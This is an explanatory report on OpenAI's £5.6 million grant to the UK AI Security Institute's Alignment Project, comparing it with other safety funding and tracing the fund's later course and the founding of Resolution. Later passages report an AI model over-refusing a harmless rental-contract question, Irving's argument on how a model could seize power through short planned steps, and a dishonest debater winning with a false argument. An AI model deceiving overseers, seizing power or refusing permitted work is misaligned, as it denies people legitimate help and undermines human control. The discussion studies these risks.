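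In the company's other research programmes, "safety" means the wellbeing of people who use AI. OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. That call has closed, and the company is looking for ways to expand the work, according to Granted, a website that lists funding opportunities. In November 2026, after signing a charter at the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI pledged another $2 million to help a research network develop ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children.

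The November pledge has clearer public protections for researchers than the February grant. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the charter gives research teams control of their conclusions and provides for publishing negative or inconclusive results. In the Alignment Project, restrictions on publication can vary by funder. OpenAI may have agreed to equally strong terms in February, but it has not published them. It could remove that doubt by applying the charter's two rules to any Alignment Project research it funds.

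### Credits and access

OpenAI's largest offer to a British research organisation came in October 2026, when the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to find new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government would put in £100 million and OpenAI would add £100 million in computing and model credits. The lab will also have access to OpenAI's models through an OpenAI programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published by OpenAI, describes the programme as trusted access for vetted developers and government partners.

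On paper, this is about 18 times the February grant of £5.6 million. But the announced value of credits is normally based on what a customer would pay, and the company's own cost may be much lower. A rough formula is

cost to the company = announced value × share of credits used × cost as a share of price

Suppose, for illustration, that the lab uses half its credits and each pound's worth costs OpenAI 40p to provide. The offer would then cost the company £20 million. It would cost as little as the February grant only if OpenAI spent 5.6p for each pound of credit offered, for example if the lab used 14% of the credits and each pound's worth cost 40p to provide. The biosecurity offer therefore probably costs more than the grant, though by much less than a factor of 18.

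Recipients can also use cash more freely than credits. A university can use cash to pay a mathematician for two years or to rent computers from any supplier, but it can use OpenAI's credits only for OpenAI's services. Those may suit a biosecurity lab that plans to use the models as tools, but they would be of little use to an economist writing a theory of incentives. Credits may also bring OpenAI future customers, because researchers who build their software around its models may find it inconvenient to switch.

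Access to a company's systems can be worth more to safety researchers than cash or credits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and the protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

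This partly answers the objection that outsiders cannot run the most useful experiments. The access is for four organisations that study OpenAI, and OpenAI did not extend it to the researchers in the Alignment Project. The two programmes could complement each other if an embedded assessor tested a method that a university group had developed, but OpenAI did not propose this in February.

### The OpenAI Foundation's much larger plans

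The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. It has not published how it will divide the money between the two, and The Hill reported in December 2025 that it had set no timetable. The $25 billion is therefore not a budget for AI safety, much less for alignment alone.

In March 2026, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, with some of this counting towards the $25 billion. His AI resilience category included biosecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety", which includes independent testing, industry standards and foundational research to prevent safety problems or detect them early.

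About two months later Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, added cybersecurity as a fourth area. He wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would announce them soon. The Foundation had not yet firmly pledged or paid this money.

The OpenAI Foundation's plans clearly include alignment. Its job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* defines model safety to include research on how to "interpret, align, and control" AI systems. But the Foundation was still looking for a "founding grantmaker" to help run this part of the programme, so it may already have made some grants in this area, but probably not many.

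The size of the model safety grants is unknown, and there is no evidence that the $130 million will be split equally among the Foundation's four areas. An equal split would give model safety $32.5 million, more than four times the February grant, and even 6% of the total would exceed $7.5 million. Biosecurity could easily take much more than a quarter because it requires equipment, vaccines and physical infrastructure. The model safety money would also have to cover testing and standards, not only alignment research.

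The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes than about AI resilience. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the recipients. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. On the same date, the Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on AI resilience, and none of the ten most recent headlines on its news page that autumn announced grants from that programme.

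IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, said in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $100 million for Alzheimer's disease and other life sciences work, the planned $130 million for resilience and the two grants just described add up to about $405 million. The rest of the $1 billion must be for other programmes or for grants that the Foundation had not announced, which could include more work on model safety.

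The Foundation's next tax returns should settle some of this. OpenAI's nonprofit signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and journalists obtained the 2025 return about a year later. On that schedule, the return listing its 2026 grants would appear in late 2027. It is unlikely to include the February grant, because that money came from the company. The company does not have to publish a similar list of its gifts.

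The Foundation's wealth explains why its plans are so much larger than anything OpenAI's nonprofit did before. Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million. A year later, after the restructuring, its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes. Most of this wealth is not cash, and its value depends on OpenAI's commercial success, so the Foundation puts some of it at risk if it funds research critical of the company.

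### What is distinctive about the February grant?

The February grant is the only programme in the table that gives cash for technical alignment research and has a public body lead the selection of projects. The Fast Grants paid for the same kind of research, but OpenAI ran them. Outsiders originally managed the AI Safety Fund's money, but much of it went to research on misuse. The biosecurity lab has strong government backing, but OpenAI contributes credits rather than cash, and the work is on a different problem.

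Leaving the choice to AISI fits OpenAI's argument for outside research better than the Fast Grants did. The company said in February that it wanted approaches that would not fail for the same reasons as its own. The Fast Grants, in 2023, invited outsiders to work on the Superalignment team's problems, such as weak-to-strong generalisation. More researchers might have helped the team's methods succeed, but if the underlying idea was wrong, the team and many of its grantees could have failed together. AISI wrote the Alignment Project's agenda before OpenAI joined, and it includes subjects such as economics and complexity theory that were not on the Superalignment team's list. Business Today (2026) quoted OpenAI as wanting ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", which would be harder to get from a programme that OpenAI designed.

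OpenAI also gave practical reasons for choosing AISI, which had experience of running research programmes and a set of proposals that experts had already reviewed. The company could therefore support research without recruiting reviewers or waiting for new applications. Funding the work through AISI also made it less dependent on OpenAI's internal politics. The Fast Grants lost their sponsors within months, when the Superalignment team closed. If OpenAI reorganises its safety staff again, AISI's scientists will still be available to advise the projects, although OpenAI must still pay any outstanding part of its pledge.

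The earlier Fast Grants programme had some advantages over the Alignment Project. It promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, while the Alignment Project took about five months from first proposals to public results. It also had a separate fellowship for students, whereas most PhD students could not lead an Alignment Project team. A young researcher with an unusual idea might have had a better chance of funding from the Fast Grants in 2024.

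AISI's role puts a government institute between OpenAI and the researchers, which none of the company's other cash programmes did. The money is still not wholly independent of OpenAI, since the fund's rules allowed backers to score proposals. The Foundation could soon give alignment research far more than $7.5 million, but on its present plan its own staff would choose the recipients. To keep the main advantage of the February grant, it could give some of its model safety money to AISI or another public body and let that body choose.

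## Is $7.5 million a large sum for this purpose?

The grant is a trivial sum for OpenAI, which took in $7.5 million every five hours in 2025. At a university, it could pay for roughly 56 years of one researcher's work. Compared with other funding for the field, the grant looked substantial by 2024 standards but much smaller by the end of 2026.

### The grant and OpenAI's means

The technology writer Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, or about $1.5 million an hour, based on audited documents that the Financial Times verified. The grant equals 0.057% of that revenue. The same share of a £40,000 salary is £23.

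The company then grew quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cited an unnamed source for revenue of $10 billion between July and September 2026. Those 92 days contain 2,208 hours, so

$10 billion ÷ 2,208 hours ≈ $4.5 million an hour

$7.5 million ÷ $4.5 million an hour ≈ 1.7 hours

However, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that it was still far from profitable. In a sense, the grant came from its investors' money. But OpenAI's losses came from how much it chose to spend on growth, and it ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash. A grant ten times as large would have used 0.3% of that cash.

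Research spending is a fairer comparison, since the grant pays for research. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so the grant equals 39 cents for every $1,000 of that. More than half of the research spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, which is about $7.5 million every six hours. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models.

The most useful comparison would be with OpenAI's own spending on alignment, but neither the published accounts nor the company's February statement includes a figure for it. If OpenAI spent 1% of its research budget on alignment, or $192 million, the grant would add 4% to that spending. The increase would be 39% if the company spent only 0.1%, and outsiders would then have good reason to worry about its internal alignment work.

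### Other funding for alignment

In July 2025 Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that estimate, OpenAI's grant equals about 63% of what Open Philanthropy spent on such projects that year. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

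The grant was also three-quarters the size of a whole programme at Schmidt Sciences, another large funder. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, mostly on better ways to test language models, at an average of about $370,000 each. OpenAI contributed API access to that programme, and the researchers it funded included Zico Kolter and Yoshua Bengio, who both advise the Alignment Project.

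OpenAI described the Alignment Project, with its own contribution included, as one of the largest funds ever set up for alignment work outside the labs. That is fair, though the British research agency ARIA had already announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which is more than twice the size of the £27 million Alignment Project.

Safety funding then grew fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. It lists $60 million and $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Its totals for all funders are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, including a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation.

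These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the 2026 figure for Longview assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The totals also cover much more than technical alignment, including work on misuse, AI welfare and efforts to restrict AI development, so they aren't directly comparable to the $12 million for 2024. If a tenth of the 2026 money went to technical alignment, that would be $180 million, and OpenAI's grant would equal about 4% of it.

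Individual organisations now receive sums as large as the whole Alignment Project. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. At February's exchange rate, that is about £27 million, the amount the Alignment Project divided among 60 teams. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reported that FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, had more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025.

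| Funding | Amount | OpenAI's grant as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, February 2025 | $10 million | 75% |
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment and oversight, 2024 | About $12 million | 63% |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, 2025 | $36 million | 21% |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | 9% |
| Longview Philanthropy, all AI safety, expected in 2026 | $350 million | 2% |
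| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety, expected in 2026 | $1 billion | 0.75% |

OpenAI's grant is harder to compare with funding from other AI companies. Anthropic and Microsoft have not said how much they gave to the Alignment Project. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. Even with the credits counted at face value, the company would have to make 150 grants of that size to match OpenAI's $7.5 million. But researchers can use Tinker to retrain a model and see whether its safeguards survive, which they can't do by sending questions to a finished model.

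Much of the new philanthropic money depends on the value of AI companies. Smith's article cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, which might support about $40 billion a year in giving to all causes. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices. Anthropic has since listed its shares, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

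*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions for a strategy meeting, begins with the question of how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspected that older donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had also invested heavily in AI. One commenter thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI stalled. But a research group that had to dismiss its staff could not quickly rebuild if progress resumed. Government money gives the Alignment Project some protection against this, but OpenAI's contribution adds little.

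### What an average grant buys

The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000. The table below uses illustrative round prices to show what that could pay for. Real costs vary a lot between countries and universities.

| | Assumed price | Average grant (£450,000) | OpenAI's whole contribution (£5.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student for four years | £120,000 | 3 or 4 students | About 47 students |
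| A research post for a year, with overheads | £100,000 | 4.5 years | 56 years |
| An advanced AI processor for an hour | £2 | 225,000 hours, or 26 processors for a year | 2.8 million hours, or 320 processors for a year |

OpenAI's 2023 fellowships offered more per student, at $150,000 a year including research costs. At that rate, an average Alignment Project grant would cover four student-years, and OpenAI's whole contribution would cover 50.

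Each row assumes that a team spends its whole grant on one item, but most teams need a mixture. Employing two researchers for a year and a half would use £300,000 of an average grant, leaving £150,000, enough to rent about six processors for the same period. The team could use those to adapt and study small or medium-sized models, but not to train a model comparable to a frontier lab's best. Many grants would also end before a new doctoral student could finish.

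### The "rounding error" criticism

When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund, Quinn called its £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development and asked how seriously the companies and the British government were taking the effort (*OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*).

His arithmetic is sound. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI alone aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030. The entire fund, from all backers, equals six cents for every $1,000 of that.

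But the ratio is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of how much money the research needs. Data centres are expensive because they contain a lot of hardware, and building more of them does not make it harder to prove a result about AI debate. The fund is also only part of what its backers spend on safety. If OpenAI had a large and well-documented internal alignment programme, a small outside grant would be less of a concern.

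One reply to Quinn is that theoretical work is cheap. Economists designing rules for an AI with hidden goals need time, colleagues and perhaps some computing power. For them £450,000 is a generous grant, and ten times as much would not produce ten times as many ideas. The reply is weaker for the fund's experimental projects. Researchers testing whether a training method works on large models have to train large models, because a result from a small one may not carry over.

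If good research is this cheap, OpenAI can also be criticized for not funding much more of it. Giving an average grant to each of the 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing would have cost about £18 million, or some five and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue at the rate of late 2026. Some of those proposals may not have deserved funding, but OpenAI could clearly have afforded them all.

Supporters could also reply that a modest sum can bring new people into the field. A first grant gives a mathematician or economist a reason to spend a year on alignment, and some will stay after the money runs out. If they do, universities will pay for years of further work. The AI Security Institute received applications from 466 institutions, so there is interest. It has not published how many of the successful applicants were new to alignment, and it will take several years to see how many remain.

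Newcomers need more than a first grant to stay in the field. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety favour researchers who choose less ambitious problems. A researcher who spends two years on a bold theory that fails may have little to show the next funder. The Alignment Project would help most with this if it judged applicants for later grants partly on the quality of their earlier attempts, including failed ones.

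Attracting people can also do harm if they work on the wrong thing. Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's advisers, replied to Braun that research into the internal workings of models had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who did it could have done something more useful. Many researchers would dispute that example. Still, a project uses its researchers' time as well as money, and that time may be worth more than the grant.

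### Is money or people the limit?

If there are too few good projects, more money achieves little. A simple formula makes the point. Let M be the money available, c the average cost of a project and N the number of proposals good enough to fund. Then

projects funded = the smaller of M/c and N

AISI judged 60 proposals good enough to fund in the first round. Without OpenAI's contribution, it could have funded only about 48 of them, and the other 12 or so would have been turned down for lack of money. This would be wrong only if AISI lowered its standards when the extra money arrived, and nothing suggests that it did.

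By the same formula, funding all 101 shortlisted teams would have cost about £45 million. To use more than that, AISI would have needed more good applicants, larger projects or a lower standard. It would also have needed more of its own scientists' time to advise the extra teams.

In the wider field, a shortage of people was probably becoming a tighter limit than money by late 2026. Funding seems to have roughly tripled in a year, and the number of experienced researchers cannot grow that fast. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to start ambitious safety projects, on the grounds that there are critical problems "that no one owns". A funder with plenty of good proposals would have less need to advertise for them. In July, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduced a public debate by asking whether donors could find enough talented people to absorb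 the new wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff.

This shortage is mainly of people who can start and run organisations, and of specialists whom the labs also want to hire. The Alignment Project draws largely on academics who already have a post and a university to employ their assistants. A funder can therefore have more money than it can spend well on new nonprofits while a good university team lacks funding. In 2025, Schmidt Sciences similarly described academic expertise in AI as underused.

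Funders can also increase the number of researchers if they commit money for long enough. A university is more likely to take on a doctoral student or create a permanent post if it knows the funding will last. OpenAI announced a single sum in February and no further payments. If it had promised $7.5 million a year for four years, long enough to train a group of new researchers, the $30 million total would have equaled less than seven hours of its revenue at the late 2026 rate.

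## What has happened to the fund since the grant?

AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year. Members of the team that ran the fund left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, which then won a grant of up to $160 million. In October the UK government gave AISI another £120 million but did not name alignment as one of the purposes of the money. Nothing suggests that the 60 funded projects have lost any funding, but it is unclear who now advises them.

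### The second round

When it announced the first grants in February, the AI Security Institute wrote that applications for the next round would "open this summer". The UK government gave the same timing in its press release about OpenAI and Microsoft. In March, The Alignment Project's research agenda still listed summer as the probable time for applications to reopen.

By mid-August the plan had changed. The AI Security Institute wrote on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. It still called the 2025 competition the fund's "first round" and said the backers might consider larger projects in future, so a second round in 2027 or later remains possible.

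The AI Security Institute (AISI) directed researchers to its general *Grants* page for news. At the end of May, that page listed two older schemes and no new call for alignment research. One was the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The other, for which 20 projects had already been chosen, covers how AI could disrupt infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. If AISI's next academic grants resemble these, they will be much smaller than the Alignment Project's largest awards and may mostly fund work on problems other than alignment.

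All sixteen backers, including OpenAI, were still listed on the fund's website in August. The list doesn't show whether anyone has offered more money.

OpenAI's grant was for the first round, so the delay mainly affects other researchers. The 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing and anyone who first heard of the fund in February had reason to expect another round within months.

### Resolution

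Resolution launched in mid-2026 under the name Sequent. Its founding post cites a paper from May, so it launched no earlier than that. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. One of the four, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured mathematics post to work on alignment. According to Resolution, more researchers from AISI's alignment team joined them.

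The founding post still listed Irving as chief scientist of AISI. He had left by the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. He spoke of his time in government in the past tense and said he was moving to Berkeley, California, where Resolution has its main office. It is unclear when he left, or whether AISI gave up its summer plan before or after its staff decided to leave. Neither AISI's notice nor Resolution's founding post connects the two events.

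The founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now. It made its decision within six weeks of the first conversation, much less time than the Alignment Project's first round took.

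Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this grant as its largest for AI safety. At February's exchange rate, the base amount alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million and 14 times OpenAI's contribution. With the conditional part, the grant is more than four times the fund.

### Irving's case that alignment is not on track

Resolution headed its argument "Alignment is not on track", but the text below is more cautious. Resolution writes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may arrive in the next few years, and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. Irving thinks superintelligence could come within two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of the interview.

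Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading labs all rely on some mixture of three methods: training a model to have a good character, using AI systems to help supervise the training of stronger ones, and monitoring the results closely. He thinks this could work but says nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the labs' evidence comes from models that people can still more or less supervise. Once models pass human ability, their own judgement will increasingly shape the training of their successors, and a small fault might grow.

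His example comes from Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did so fairly well. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, because the good behavior it had learned for answering questions did not carry over to poetry.

Sparrow was a weak model, and better ones may generalise better. Irving accepted this possibility but thought the labs relied on it too heavily. He said that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had mistaken his question about a rental contract for something like a cyber-attack. This is weak evidence, because a separate safety filter could have caused the refusal. The midtraining experiment that the Alignment Project helped to fund is stronger evidence for his view, because it used much newer models than Sparrow.

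Irving recalled having the same disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving expected a sudden change somewhere above human level, beyond which none of the earlier data would apply. Today's models can't settle the question because they are all below the level where he predicts the change.

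The interviewer, Tom Reed, raised another objection, which he attributed to Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Developers train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month. Taking over the world would take longer, so training would never reward a model for trying. Irving replied that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model that can write a plan in a week, carry out each step in less than a week and correct its mistakes might complete a project lasting years. Short training tasks therefore do not guarantee safety, though Irving said it was unclear whether a model would choose to seize power.

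He also described how researchers first saw a dishonest debater win with a tangled argument. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. One winning tactic was a long, plausible but false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. The newer version of AI debate described earlier is meant to deal with such arguments.

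Current AI models are poor subjects for studying this because, Irving says, their debates fall apart after a few turns. He therefore wants to study future systems indirectly, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce a problem that is expected to appear later.

### What can one large organisation do that a grant fund can't?

Resolution argues that its lines of research depend on each other. Game theory might show that a debate between two AI systems has a safe equilibrium, a state in which both are honest and neither would gain by changing its strategy. That result is useless if training never reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory could show whether it will. In the Alignment Project, an economist and a learning theorist would normally have separate grants at separate universities. If they exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in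 three years, they would have six exchanges, as many as colleagues in one building could have in a week.

A large organisation can also spend more on automation. Resolution plans to use AI systems for much of its mathematics and experimental work, which takes a lot of computing power. It wants to use the strongest models, and it expects that labs may refuse to share them with outsiders whose security is poor. Good security is expensive, but one organisation can spread the cost over all its projects, which a university team with £450,000 can't do.

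It is harder to say whether automated research will produce reliable results. AI systems can already prove theorems and run experiments, but Resolution thinks they are worse than the best researchers at choosing which ones matter. It hopes that checking theory and experiments against each other will reveal errors in both, but its founders wrote that they were "not confident that automation will work in time".

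In a single organisation, one person's mistaken idea can affect all of the work. Resolution's research directors will choose their own topics and staff, but they will all report to Irving, and for now all the money comes from one funder. Sixty teams at many universities are less exposed to this risk, even with a shared agenda.

Resolution chose to stay outside the labs partly so it could speak out if it found alignment was harder than the labs believed. Its first grant includes no money from them. But it hopes to raise much more later, and it expects the OpenAI Foundation and people enriched by Anthropic's share sale to become large donors to the field. It will also need the labs' permission to use their unreleased models, so in time it could face the same questions about independence as AISI.

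The Alignment Project welcomed newcomers to the field, whereas Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much training. Resolution acknowledged that recruiting experienced researchers might leave fewer opportunities for beginners. Other organisations may fill part of the gap. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

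### The October spending plan

The UK government promised AISI more money while the future of the alignment fund was uncertain. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on research, technical standards and testing new AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) itemised £621 million of the wider plan and listed no separate sum for alignment.

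"Research" is broad enough to include alignment, so AISI could use part of the £120 million for grants. Repeating the first round in full, without outside backers, would take 22.5% of that money. But the government has not promised to do this, and an institute that mainly tests models has other uses for the money. It is also unclear how many years the £120 million must cover.

The Budget four days later included a measure closer to the fund's subject. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that the chancellor, John Healey, would spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit could use the research that the Alignment Project funds on how to contain such systems, but its job is to deal with incidents, and it would not replace a research fund. The largest security item in the plan was £165 million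 for biosecurity, including the laboratory that OpenAI is supporting with credits.

### What this means for the 60 funded projects

The projects are on different timetables. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would be flexible about each funding package. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant should last until about early 2028, while the four Canadian projects are guaranteed only one year of funding. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* refers to a project duration of four to six months.

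Any teams that received six-month grants and started in February would have finished in August. AISI said on its website that month that a similar programme was unlikely that year, so a team with a promising result would have had to find another funder or stop. Teams with two-year grants have until 2028, and AISI may have opened a new programme by then.

The departures from the AI Security Institute (AISI) should not stop anyone's payments, because each host institution's agreement is with a funder, not an individual scientist. They could affect the quality of the research sponsors' advice, because AISI has lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team. In August AISI was still offering grantees the alignment team's support, but it did not say who remained or which projects had lost a sponsor.

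The sponsors' knowledge matters for assessing projects as well as advising them, because the fund's staff review a final report from each one. An official with no background in the subject might struggle to judge whether a new theorem does what the team promised. AISI can draw on outside experts, so people who moved to Resolution could still advise their old projects, but neither organisation has said that they do.

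OpenAI's decision to work through AISI therefore gave the researchers less protection than it seemed to in February. It protected them from another reorganisation at OpenAI like the one that disrupted the Fast Grants, but some of AISI's own alignment scientists left within months.

Resolution may be able to help some of them continue, because it has a small budget for grants to outside researchers. Its list of interests includes complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, which are all on the Alignment Project's agenda. The list doesn't include cryptography or cognitive science, which are also on the agenda, though Resolution says the list is not final. Researchers in those two fields may find it harder to replace the fund's support.
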